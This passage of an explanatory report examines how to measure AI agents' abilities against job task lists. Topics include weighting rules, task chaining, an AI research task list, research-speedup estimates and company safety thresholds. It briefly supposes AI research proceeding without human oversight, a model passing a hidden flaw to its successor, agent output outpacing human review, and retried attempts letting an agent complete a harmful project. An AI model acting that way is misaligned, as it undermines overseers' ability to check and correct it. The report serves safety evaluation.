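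Lee and colleagues used software to measure how similar each skill file's description was to nearly 18,000 O\*NET task statements. They then averaged the results for each of 748 occupations, giving more weight to important tasks. The index ranks occupations by how closely their tasks resemble the skill files, but it does not estimate what share of the work agents do.

The ranking is closer to predictions of what AI can do than to records of chatbot use. The index rises with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls as pay rises among those that require a master's degree or more. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly paid experts do work that is hard to specify in advance, or that they choose to delegate slowly. Another possible explanation is that the people who publish on GitHub are mostly technical and know too little about such work to write instructions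 for it.

Writing a skill file takes more effort than typing a question, so the files are better evidence that someone intended to delegate. They don't show whether an agent ran the instructions, whether it succeeded or who checked the result. They also don't establish the writer's occupation, since a programmer can write a file about contract law. The index measures similarity of wording, and the capability measure it resembles consists of ratings by a Google model, which are predictions.

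### When ability and use diverge

Each kind of evidence can change even if AI's abilities don't:

| Evidence | What researchers observe | What could raise the figure without better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Raters' opinions about possible time savings | A more optimistic rater |
| Tested performance | Graded results on particular cases | Easier cases or more lenient grading |
| Use | Survey answers or conversations | Lower prices, looser rules or new habits |
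| Skill files | Published instructions for agents | More people sharing their files |

For prescribing medical treatments, AI capability and actual use could differ widely. Based on the task's exposure, about 25 percent of the people who do it would be expected to use AI for it, close to the highest rate predicted for any activity in Bick and colleagues' list of outliers, but only 4.9 percent do. Even if an AI system chose the right drug and dose in 98 of 100 realistic test cases, a doctor might not use it, because the law generally requires a licensed person to approve the prescription and that person is liable for mistakes. A clinic might decide that connecting the system securely to its patient records costs too much. A doctor who has prescribed the same drug a thousand times may not think to ask the system. If the rules changed, use could rise quickly without any improvement in the system.

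Half of the people who research laws and precedents use AI for it, far above the predicted 28 percent. Yet legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family in the MIT worker ratings. The two studies cover different tasks and models, so they don't prove that lawyers are using a bad tool, and a flawed answer can still save time if a lawyer checks it. But the comparison is a good reason not to treat widespread use as a measure of how well AI performs a task.

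Low use is the more misleading signal for safety. If almost nobody uses AI for a task, an evaluator might conclude that AI can't do it, when people are actually holding back because of a rule that someone with bad intentions would ignore.

### What usage records reveal about autonomy

Usage records show how much work people choose to leave to an agent, whereas in a benchmark the evaluator decides this. In the June edition, Anthropic rates how much people delegate on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions average 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork sessions. About two-thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. For example, the median conversation that produces a blog post in chat or Cowork has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session for a blog post has one human prompt.

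A gap of 0.26 points remains when both groups use Claude Sonnet, so the product affects autonomy separately from the model. A single prompt is also ambiguous evidence of autonomy, because the agent may have needed no help, or the user may have accepted a mediocre draft or fixed it elsewhere.

Records from inside a company can also show whether people are keeping up with their agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, so this doesn't mean agents did six-sevenths of the work. The more worrying finding is that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Benchmarks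 don't measure this loss of human review, because graders normally examine every result.

Simple rates of use are much less informative about autonomy. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 87 percent of computer and information research scientists use AI at work, the highest rate of any occupation. That rate cannot rise much further, and it would be the same whether AI did a tenth of their research or nearly all of it. Agent hours per employee, or the share of output that people review, could keep changing long after everyone had started using AI.

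Usage records don't show capabilities that nobody uses or that a model's safeguards block. They also arrive late. The January edition of Anthropic's index describes conversations from November 2025, just before the company released Claude Opus 4.5. A developer may use a model for research before releasing it, but only the developer has records of that use, so outsiders depend on what it publishes.

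## How task scores are combined into a score for a job

To estimate how much of a job an agent could do, evaluators have to combine its test results on individual tasks. The same results can make the agent look nearly ready for the job or nearly useless at it, depending on the rule used to combine them.

### One job, five scores

A hypothetical claims officer at a small insurance company has only three tasks. The officer logs a new claim every hour, which takes six minutes, and writes one decision letter a day, which takes a little over an hour and a half. The officer also investigates two disputed claims a week, which take 14 hours each. Logging therefore fills 10 percent of a 40-hour week, letters 20 percent and investigations 70 percent. An agent succeeds at 90 percent of the logging, 80 percent of the letters and 20 percent of the investigations.

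| Rule | Weights (logging, letters, investigations) | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33, 33, 33 | 63% | How well does the agent do on the average entry in the task list? |
| Importance | 33, 29, 38 | 61% | How well does it do if tasks that workers rate as important count for more? |
| Frequency | 85, 11, 4 | 86% | What share of the separate pieces of work would it get right? |
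| Time share | 10, 20, 70 | 39% | What share of working hours goes to work it would get right? |
| All three tasks | none (multiply the success rates) | 14% | How often would it handle a disputed claim correctly from start to finish? |

The equal-weight score depends on how the list happens to divide the job into task statements. If O\*NET split investigations into four statements and the agent succeeded at 20 percent of each, its score would drop from 63 to 42 percent, although neither the job nor the agent had changed.

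Weighting tasks by importance does little to account for how long they take. The table assumes importance ratings of 4, 3.5 and 4.5 on O\*NET's five-point scale. A core task must be rated at least 3, so one core task can count for at most five-thirds as much as another, even if it takes a hundred times as long.

The 14 percent figure assumes that failures are independent. If the agent's other mistakes all fall on claims that it also fails to investigate properly, it handles 20 percent of disputed claims correctly. If they fall on the claims it investigates well, it may handle none correctly. The three success rates can't narrow this range, so an evaluator has to test the agent on whole claims to find the actual figure.

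### Estimating the missing hours

O\*NET lacks data on how much time workers spend on each task, so researchers have used substitutes, such as double weights for core tasks or, in Mercor's benchmark map, an AI model's estimates of each task's share of work time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried asking a model how long tasks take, but when combined with O\*NET's task frequencies, its answers added up to more hours than people work. They developed a method that asks the model only which of two tasks takes longer.

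The calculation begins with O\*NET's survey of how often workers do each task. "Hourly or more" counts as seven times a day, "several times daily" as two and "daily" as one. Rarer frequencies count as fractions based on federal data about working hours, and workers who never do the task count as zero. The average over all respondents is the task's expected daily frequency.

GPT-5.2 then compares every pair of tasks in an occupation and picks the one that takes longer to do once. The researchers discard pairs where the model can't determine which takes longer, rates the two as equal, or gives its answer a probability below 70 percent. They rank the tasks from the remaining comparisons using Copeland's method, a voting rule based on wins and losses, where a task wins a comparison if it is picked as the longer one.

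The last step converts the ranking into hours. The tasks have to fill seven hours a day, which leaves an hour of a standard working day for breaks and unlisted work. If $f_t$ is the daily frequency of task $t$ and $d_t$ the time it takes to do once, the researchers solve

$$\max\,(d_{\text{longest}} - d_{\text{shortest}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_t f_t\, d_t = 7, \quad d_i \ge d_j + \varepsilon$$

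where the second condition applies whenever task $i$ ranks above task $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a minimum gap between neighbors in the ranking. No duration can be negative. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that software solves quickly. A task's time share is $f_t d_t / 7$.

For the claims officer, the frequencies are about 7 a day for logging, 1 for letters and 0.4 for investigations. With a minimum gap of one hour, the program assigns no time to logging, one hour to a letter and 15 hours to an investigation, which gives the agent a score of 29 percent. But letting each task fill a third of the day would also satisfy every condition and would give a score of 63 percent. The program returns the first answer only because the researchers assume that real jobs contain very short and very long tasks.

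Real occupations have more tasks and therefore more conditions, which narrow the range of possible solutions. For each of 876 occupations, the researchers looked for the solution furthest from the published one. The solutions they found were an average of 1.5 hours away, measured over all of an occupation's tasks together. The largest distance was six hours, so in a few occupations the data hardly determine the answer. In 64 percent of occupations, the required gaps didn't all fit into seven hours, so the researchers dropped ranking conditions, starting with the shortest task, until they did. The size of $\varepsilon$ probably has a large influence in those occupations, and O\*NET doesn't measure it.

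To check the rankings, the researchers had 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including lawyers and software developers, compare the same kinds of pairs. The method put about 75 to 83 percent of pairs in the same order as the workers' combined ranking, where chance would give 50 percent. Individual workers agreed with the combined ranking about as often as the method did. This is decent evidence that the order is right, but it doesn't show that the hours are right, for example that investigations take nine times as long as letters.

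The method also estimates the time spent on a task by multiplying its average frequency by a typical duration. This overstates the time if faster workers do the task more often, as seems likely with answering customers. An average for all lawyers may also not fit either those who go to court or those who never do. Having workers record their hours by task for a few weeks would be a better check.

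### What changes when time counts

The choice of weights has a large effect on exposure scores. Massage therapists' exposed tasks, such as planning treatments, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists, make up 44 percent of the task list when core tasks count double, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that they take up only 16 percent of working time. Weighting by working time also lowers the exposed share for forest and conservation workers, from 29 to about 4 percent. It raises the share for actuaries from 37 to 89 percent, because they spend most of their day on a few exposed tasks such as analyzing statistics and calculating premiums.

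Weighting tasks by time lowers the scores of most occupations but raises those of the most exposed. It also replaces 11 of the 25 highest-scoring occupations. Nine of the 11 that drop out are clerical or customer service jobs, including telemarketers and travel agents, while the new entries include economists, statisticians and judicial law clerks. A government deciding whom to retrain would therefore choose a rather different group of workers from the older list than from the time-weighted one.

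The older weights are poor substitutes for time. Whether a task is core or supplemental explains only 1.3 percent of the variation in estimated time. Importance is a better substitute, and importance multiplied by frequency is better still. Frequency alone is the worst. Its ranking is significantly related to the time ranking in only 131 of the 876 occupations, and in those the relationship is negative on average.

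*Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) bases its task shares entirely on frequency. It converts O\*NET's frequency categories into yearly counts, from 1 for "yearly or less" to 2,080 for "hourly or more", and divides each task's count by the total for the occupation. The result equals a time share only if every task takes equally long each time. For the claims officer, this method would assign 85 percent of the work to logging, which takes 10 percent of the week.

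Bouquet and Sheffi tested how much this problem matters. They used an AI model to sort tasks into routine and non-routine, then assumed that non-routine tasks take twice as long. The original shares still explained 86 percent of the variation in the new ones. When they assumed that non-routine tasks take five times as long, the figure fell to 56 percent. They argue that frequency should matter much more than duration, because durations rarely differ by more than a factor of ten, while yearly counts differ by a factor of up to 2,080.

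The test is too weak to settle the matter because it gives all non-routine tasks the same factor. A lawyer's ten-minute phone call and two-week brief may both be non-routine, but the brief takes nearly 500 times as long. The negative result for frequency isn't fully independent evidence either, since the linear program is designed to make long tasks as long as possible, and long tasks tend to be rare. The frequency method needs no guesses about duration and comes with margins of error. It is a reasonable choice for counting how often an agent would be useful, but a risky one for estimating hours.

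Its main finding is that an occupation's work is concentrated in a few tasks. The three largest tasks make up about 31 percent of the work on average, compared with 16 percent if work were divided equally among 19 tasks, the median number per occupation. An evaluator with money for only a few tests per occupation would therefore learn much more by testing the largest tasks than by picking tasks at random.

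### When one weak task spoils the rest

Weighting tasks by their share of work time, even when the shares are perfectly accurate, assumes that success on one task is worth the same whatever happens on the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) drops this assumption. The title refers to the single faulty seal that caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and to a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer in which one bad step can ruin a whole product. The tasks in such a process are complements, meaning that doing one well makes the others worth more.

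In the version that aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through, a worker divides $h$ hours equally among $n$ tasks. The quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity $a$, and output is the product of all the qualities. If machines take over $k$ tasks and do them at quality $\theta$, output changes from

$$\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{n} \quad \text{to} \quad \theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

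because the worker can spend the freed time on the remaining tasks. Suppose there are three tasks, each with a quality of 1, and a machine takes over one at a quality of 0.9. The other two now get half as much time again, so output rises from 1 to $0.9 \times 1.5 \times 1.5$, or about 2. Output would rise even if the machine's work were only half as good as the worker's.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices that add up tasks overstate how many workers AI will displace. If AI automates two of a job's three tasks, the job may become more valuable and its wage may rise, because the remaining task limits the quality of everything else. The argument is convincing about the direction of this effect, but the effect's size depends on quality rising in proportion to the time spent on the remaining task. A claims officer who spends 21 hours on an investigation instead of 14 will probably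 do it better, but is unlikely to do it 50 percent better.

For an agent working alone, complementary tasks make the average misleading in a different way. If the agent's success at investigations rises from 20 to 40 percent, its equal-weight average rises from 63 to 70 percent, but the share of disputed claims it handles correctly doubles from 14 to 29 percent. Perfect logging would raise the average by three points and the share handled correctly by less than two. The contrast is greater in longer jobs. An agent that improves from 90 to 99 percent on each of 20 independent steps gains nine points on average, while its chance of completing all 20 rises from 12 to 82 percent.

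Job losses could also come suddenly. aleximas points out that a company gains much more from automating a worker's only remaining task than from automating one of 20, because only the first saves the whole wage. Long-distance truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, may therefore be at greater risk than management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores. A commenter on the post adds that a job with many tasks could look safe, and even become better paid, until the last few tasks are automated at once.

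Multiplying task scores is not always right. The claims officer logs 40 claims a week and investigates two, so most claims never go through all three tasks. The 14 percent applies only to disputed claims, and using it for the whole job would make the agent look much worse than it is. Evaluators need to know which tasks feed into one another, but O\*NET doesn't record this.

### Changing the job to suit the agent

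An employer can change the job before giving it to the agent. The insurance company could send all disputed claims to a specialist and let the agent handle claims that need only logging and a letter. If failures are independent, the agent would get 72 percent of those claims right, with no improvement in the model.

Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who reads images and advises other doctors. If AI reads the images, the hospital can combine the advising with supervision of the AI system, or give the two tasks to different people. A score for the radiologist's original job then describes a job that may soon disappear. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that AI could lead companies to regroup tasks into different jobs without automating any of them, by making it easier to pass work between people without losing context.

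Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, work out when it pays to let AI do several steps in a row. In their model, a person checks only the last step of such a chain, and the AI repeats the whole chain until the result passes. If $q_i$ is the AI's success rate on step $i$ and one check takes time $t$, the expected human time is

$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

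With the success rates from the invented job, the agent needs about seven attempts on average to get a disputed claim right. If a supervisor can check each finished file in half an hour, the checking takes about three and a half hours in total, compared with nearly 16 hours for the officer to do the work. The agent would then save most of the work even though it fails 86 percent of the time. If each check takes more than about two and a quarter hours, the agent saves nothing.

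Under this rule, it can make sense to give AI a step that people do better. In one of the paper's examples, a person needs 6 units of time for the middle step of three, while the AI succeeds at it only 30 percent of the time and would need 11.7 units of checking if it did that step alone. But putting all three steps in one chain takes 15.6 units, compared with 35.4 when each step goes to whoever needs less time for it. The chain avoids a slow first step and a separate check in the middle.

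The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. The cheapest plan uses no AI when the two kinds alternate, but when the suitable steps are consecutive, AI does both and a person checks once. Any weighted average of the four task scores would be the same in both cases.

Records of AI use fit the model. Demirer and colleagues combined exposure ratings and Anthropic's usage data with two sources on the order in which work is done, one documented by practitioners and one generated by a language model from O\*NET's tasks. AI was used on consecutive steps more often than expected by chance, and among similar steps, those whose neighbors involved AI were more likely to involve it too. These are correlations, so they don't prove that companies deliberately build chains.

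*Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, provides evidence that reorganization matters. Some of the startups received information about how other companies had reorganized production around AI. These startups found 44 percent more uses for AI, completed 12 percent more tasks and had 1.9 times the revenue of the rest, without needing more labor. The revenue gains were largest among the most successful tenth of companies, so a typical company is unlikely to double its sales. Startups can also reorganize more easily than a hospital or a court.

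The weak point of the chaining argument is its assumption that a person can check whether a result is good by looking only at the end of the chain, and that this takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. Someone who reads a persuasive report on a disputed claim may not notice that the agent misread a date in the first document. Repeated attempts would then produce a report that passes the check but may not be correct.

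### Rules for forecasts and for warnings

Time shares are the best starting point for an economic forecast, because employers pay for hours. The forecaster then has to decide whether to weight occupations by employment or by wages. Bouquet and Sheffi find that tasks exposed to AI through additional software account for 42 percent of employment but 52 percent of wages, since better-paid people do more of them. Employment weights suit a forecast of how many people AI will affect, and wage weights suit a forecast of how much employers could save.

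Success rates and bottlenecks can change a forecast as much as the weights do. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Anthropic had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labor productivity growth. Accounting for how often Claude fails reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, before a further adjustment for essential tasks that AI can't speed up. For single jobs, Anthropic weights tasks by importance as well as success, but time is a better weight than importance for estimating how much of the working day Claude could take over.

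None of these scores is a forecast of job losses. If an agent could do the work that takes up 39 percent of a claims officer's hours, the company might employ fewer officers, or it might settle claims faster and attract more customers. Gans writes that a forecaster has to answer separately, among other questions, how demand will respond and whether automation removes the expert or the easy part of the job. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a study of job postings in 39 countries, which found that automation predicts stagnating wages and lost jobs only when it lowers the expertise a job requires.

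A safety warning needs a different rule, because the danger is that an agent completes a harmful project even once. The hours people normally spend on each part are irrelevant, and good results on the easy parts can't make up for a step the agent never gets right. The rule should start with the chance of completing the whole project, but a low chance on one attempt is not reassuring, because an agent with a 14 percent chance of success would succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 96 percent of the time. Where each step can be checked separately, ten tries per step would raise the claims agent's chance of finishing to 89 percent.

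Demirer and colleagues wrote about companies, but their reasoning applies to people with dangerous aims, who can also repeat attempts, reorder the work and do the hardest step themselves. Retries help less if the agent fails for the same reason every time, or if a failed attempt alerts someone who can stop the next one. Evaluators therefore can't calculate the risk from task scores alone. They would need to run whole projects many times and report how often the agent finishes on the first attempt, how often it finishes within a fixed budget, and how many hours of human help it needs to get past the steps where it fails.

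## A purpose-made task list for AI research and development

Among the dangerous capabilities an AI system might develop, AI research is the easiest to describe with an occupational task list, because people do it for a living and can describe their work. A survey of workers would not identify a capability such as copying itself to outside computers, because no one does that as a job.

Evaluators treat AI's ability to do AI research as a danger sign because it could create a feedback loop in which each new system arrives sooner than the last. Ho calls this an intelligence explosion and notes that it could start well before AI does all the research, since automating part of the work already speeds up the rest. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human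 oversight" because they are still uncertain about alignment, or whether AI systems have the aims their developers intended. A model with a hidden flaw might build the same flaw into its successor.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme case of such a loop may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that existing benchmarks are insufficient for measuring the trend.

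### O\*NET's fifteen tasks

The closest O\*NET occupation to an AI researcher is Computer and Information Research Scientists, which had 40,300 workers in 2024. O\*NET OnLine lists 15 tasks for it. One is "Design computers and the software that runs them", which covers everything from a phone app to a supercomputer. Another combines maintaining network hardware with directing security. At least six are about running a department: assigning work, meeting managers and vendors, setting organizational goals, directing daily operations, hiring and training staff, and managing budgets. None of the 15 mentions training a model, preparing data or running an experiment.

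The software list on the same page comes closer to the work. It includes TensorFlow and PyTorch, two standard tools for building neural networks, although O\*NET classifies PyTorch as database query software. An evaluator could guess from the list that some of these scientists train models, but not what they decide or check while training them.

With equal weights, an agent that did all of the tasks except the six management tasks would score 60 percent, or nine out of fifteen. A reader could conclude from that score that people still did a large part of the research, when the agent would be doing nearly all of it.

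### Epoch AI's alternative

In an earlier Epoch AI study, *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed researchers about their jobs. They thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and most predicted that AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate research.

In June 2026, Ho proposed a full list of more than 60 tasks in six categories, based on a literature review and brainstorming. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. They follow the research cycle, and each has its own inputs and outputs. Run, for example, might start with a finished benchmark and the software around it, and end with a set of results.

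The Run category has three subcategories: monitoring runs, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping a model available to its users. Monitoring means watching a training or evaluation run, catching problems as they appear and getting the run back on course. If a model's error rate suddenly jumps in the second week of training, for example, someone has to work out whether the cause is bad data, a failing chip or harmless noise, and whether to go back to an earlier saved copy. An evaluator could test an agent on this by replaying the records of past runs with known faults. None of O\*NET's 15 tasks is specific enough to suggest such a test.

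Ho splits a task when AI would plausibly take over two parts of it at very different times, which makes the list well suited to tracking automation. The list is also more detailed where a task requires research taste, the judgment of what is worth trying, because people disagree about how soon AI will have it. Ho considered organizing the tasks by stage of model development instead, but work such as writing code for experiments would then have appeared several times.

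Each task has a rating for how much current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | All the work |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
| 3 | Large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
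| 4 | Most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Ho acknowledges that the scale is subjective and invites others to replace the ratings with better measurements, such as companies' internal benchmarks. The ratings also combine what AI can do with what companies allow it to do. A task could stay at 4 because AI can't do it unsupervised or because a company insists on a human signature.

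An average of the ratings would be misleading for safety purposes. If 58 of 60 tasks reached 5 and the two hardest stayed at 2, the average would be 4.9. Moving a task from 0 to 1 would also raise the average as much as moving one from 4 to 5, although only the second change removes human supervision. A developer should therefore publish the individual ratings and explain why each task rated 4 isn't a 5.

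Some of Ho's other caveats concern the list itself. AI systems may never need to write a memo summarizing their results, for example, if they can share information in other ways. They may also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would not capture. People run few experiments partly because their time is expensive, whereas an AI system might run thousands of poorly chosen ones and keep whatever worked. Its ratings for choosing experiments could then stay low even as research sped up.

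### Measuring the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most detailed test of any part of this work. The benchmark has eight open-ended research problems, kept secret so that models can't learn the answers. A sample problem, not included in the benchmark, is to choose the best 500 million tokens (word fragments) for training a small language model from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The pool contains 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu, yet both languages count equally toward the score. A researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages, how to filter out spam and cookie notices, and which idea to try with the next few hours of computing.

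The model under test doesn't write any code. It describes an experiment in words, and a second AI agent, the same one in every run, carries it out and reports back. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip designed for AI work, or after 120 hours by the clock. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies, and had at least two attempt each problem under the same limits. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard. They measure skill by the ratio

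$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}}{C_{\text{model}}}$$

where $C$ is the computing time that each needs to reach the same score.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest ratio, 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40. With so few problems, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The trend over time is more certain. The ratio for the best models available at the time doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

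The quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' shows no such acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months over the whole period. The two trends are compatible, since a model that catches up with the expert early may gain little from its remaining experiments. The faster trend matters more to a company short of computing power, and the slower one matters more if progress depends on results that people couldn't have reached.

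TasteVal covers mainly the Design and Analyze categories of Epoch AI's list, and the experts were still better at parts of Analyze. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily have mistaken luck for progress. The benchmark also includes a little run monitoring, because the model can watch results come in and cancel an experiment. Fable 5.1 usually cancelled experiments because of a bug in the code and seldom because an idea was failing.

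Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had new ideas. They had an AI model classify 540 of the models' official submissions, and none contained a component missing from the existing literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most people and most of the better AI runs combined known methods, so the test doesn't show that people are more inventive. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or these problems may not need it.

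In the same test, Opus 4.8's ratio was 0.80 when it did both the planning and the coding, and 0.84 when the work was divided. The margin of error is wide, but the result gives some support to rating Design and Build separately in a task list. However, the model worked differently in the two setups, and did about three times as many training runs when it did everything itself.

TasteVal's problems are tidier than most research because each comes with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the ratio for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with only four problems, and the experts Opus was compared with could see their scores. Still, it is plausible that models do worse when they have to work out for themselves what counts as progress, as researchers often have to.

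### Choosing the problem

The problems in TasteVal are already chosen, so the benchmark misses most of the Decide category. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of problem more directly. They gave six language models the research literature as of 2025, had them propose projects, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions but fell far behind the researchers in their concrete approaches.

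This is decent evidence that models don't yet choose problems as researchers do, but weaker evidence that they choose badly, because a good proposal can score poorly if nobody had thought of it. Published papers also reflect fashion and funding. A fairer test would be to carry out a sample of the unusual proposals and see how many work, though this would take far more resources.

To avoid comparison with published work, Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers which of two research proposals they preferred. Its benchmark, TASTE, contains 92 such pairs. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the recorded preferences 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Experts often disagree about what is worth doing, so a rating of 3 or 4 for a task that requires this judgment will be less certain than the same rating for debugging.

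The gap between Design and Decide also limits what anyone can conclude from TasteVal about the future. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. The share of simulations in which better research taste alone made progress accelerate without limit rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to choose experiments, and nobody has measured whether it does.

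### How much faster research is going

Companies' own records cover more of the work but give less detail about each task. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day that its human researchers do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes research from engineering, which includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Engineering in this sense falls mostly under Epoch AI's Build and Run categories. Counts of code and agent days mainly capture these two categories, so they could rise sharply while humans still did the Decide tasks.

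Extra code may also be worth little. METR researcher Thomas Kwa suggests several reasons in a July note (METR, 2026). AI may use more than twice as many lines for the same function. It may speed people up more than twentyfold on minor programs they would never have written before, which are only 5 to 20 percent as valuable as normal code. Some researchers may also produce code that doesn't help their research, because working with agents is fun.

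Even a real gain in researchers' productivity doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because progress also depends on computing power. Estimates of the productivity increase needed to double the pace of overall progress vary widely. Kwa guesses about 3.5 times, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates about 5 times. Anthropic had said that it would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, which Redwood Research interprets as about 40 times and considers far too high.

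By November, METR's researchers had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). They believed that help from AI was much of the reason. It is unlikely that Anthropic's researchers had become 40 times as productive, so the lower estimates now look more believable, unless other causes, such as extra computing power, produced most of the speedup.

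This is probably the most important measurement of the year, but it can't be broken down by task. A doubled pace could come from faster coding, better experiments or both. Outsiders also can't check it well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way.

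### Thresholds that refer to a job

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety frameworks that set out how they will respond as their models become more capable. Jaffe and Sherburn note that all three frameworks treat automated AI research as an important capability to track. To judge how close a model is to that capability, a company needs a standard, and a human job is an obvious one.

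Anthropic used such a standard in its February 2026 risk report. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from the model automating any kind of research was therefore very low. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. One possibility at issue was that modest improvements to its harness and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

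METR (2026) found this inadequate. Each of the 16 answers moves the result by about six percentage points, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also objected to the framing and level of detail of the questions. More basically, it objected that the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

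That objection applies to any threshold that requires an agent to replace a person completely. An agent might be unable to replace an entry-level researcher because it can't keep track of a team's changing plans over several months, but it could still speed up the whole team by writing all the code and running experiments overnight. The threshold also rises each year, because as researchers hand coding to agents, an entry-level job comes to consist of whatever agents can't do.

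OpenAI has set itself a goal in similar terms. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a development goal, so reaching it doesn't by itself trigger any safeguards. The definition is more useful than the job title because it specifies the size of the tasks and what people still contribute. The definition corresponds roughly to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale, but only for well-defined tasks.

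A limit doesn't have to refer to tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is much easier to define than research ability. But as Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in the research they can do, so a company would still need to test how well its models do research.

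### How many tasks are too many

A count of automated tasks has no natural danger level, because tasks take up very different amounts of time. If people still do tasks that used to fill a share $s$ of the researchers' time, and the rest becomes instantaneous, research can speed up by at most a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s}$$

as long as people work no faster on what remains and can't skip any of it. The discussion of Kwa's note includes the simplest case. If researchers spent half their time on things other than coding, no improvement in coding could more than double their output.

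By this rule, the last few tasks matter most for speed. Automating the first half of the work at most doubles the pace. Going from 90 to 98 percent raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 50 times, although it might involve only a handful of the 60 tasks. When the list is nearly complete, the pace could therefore jump after a year in which the number of automated tasks barely changed. The maximum could also rise without any new AI ability if the developer found that it no longer needed one of the remaining tasks, such as writing memos.

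Experiments need computing power and still take time when no person has to wait for them, which makes the jump smaller. But Jaffe and Sherburn give a reason to think complete automation would still be different in kind. They added their measurements to an economic model of when AI could sustain its own progress. With AI directing every experiment and no research money going to people, progress sustained itself under most plausible assumptions. When a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress sustained itself under at most half of those assumptions.

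The last tasks left to people matter for control as well as speed. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Most of these tasks belong under Decide, and they also let people stop a project that is going wrong. A company letting AI take over those decisions would be cause for alarm even if research got no faster.

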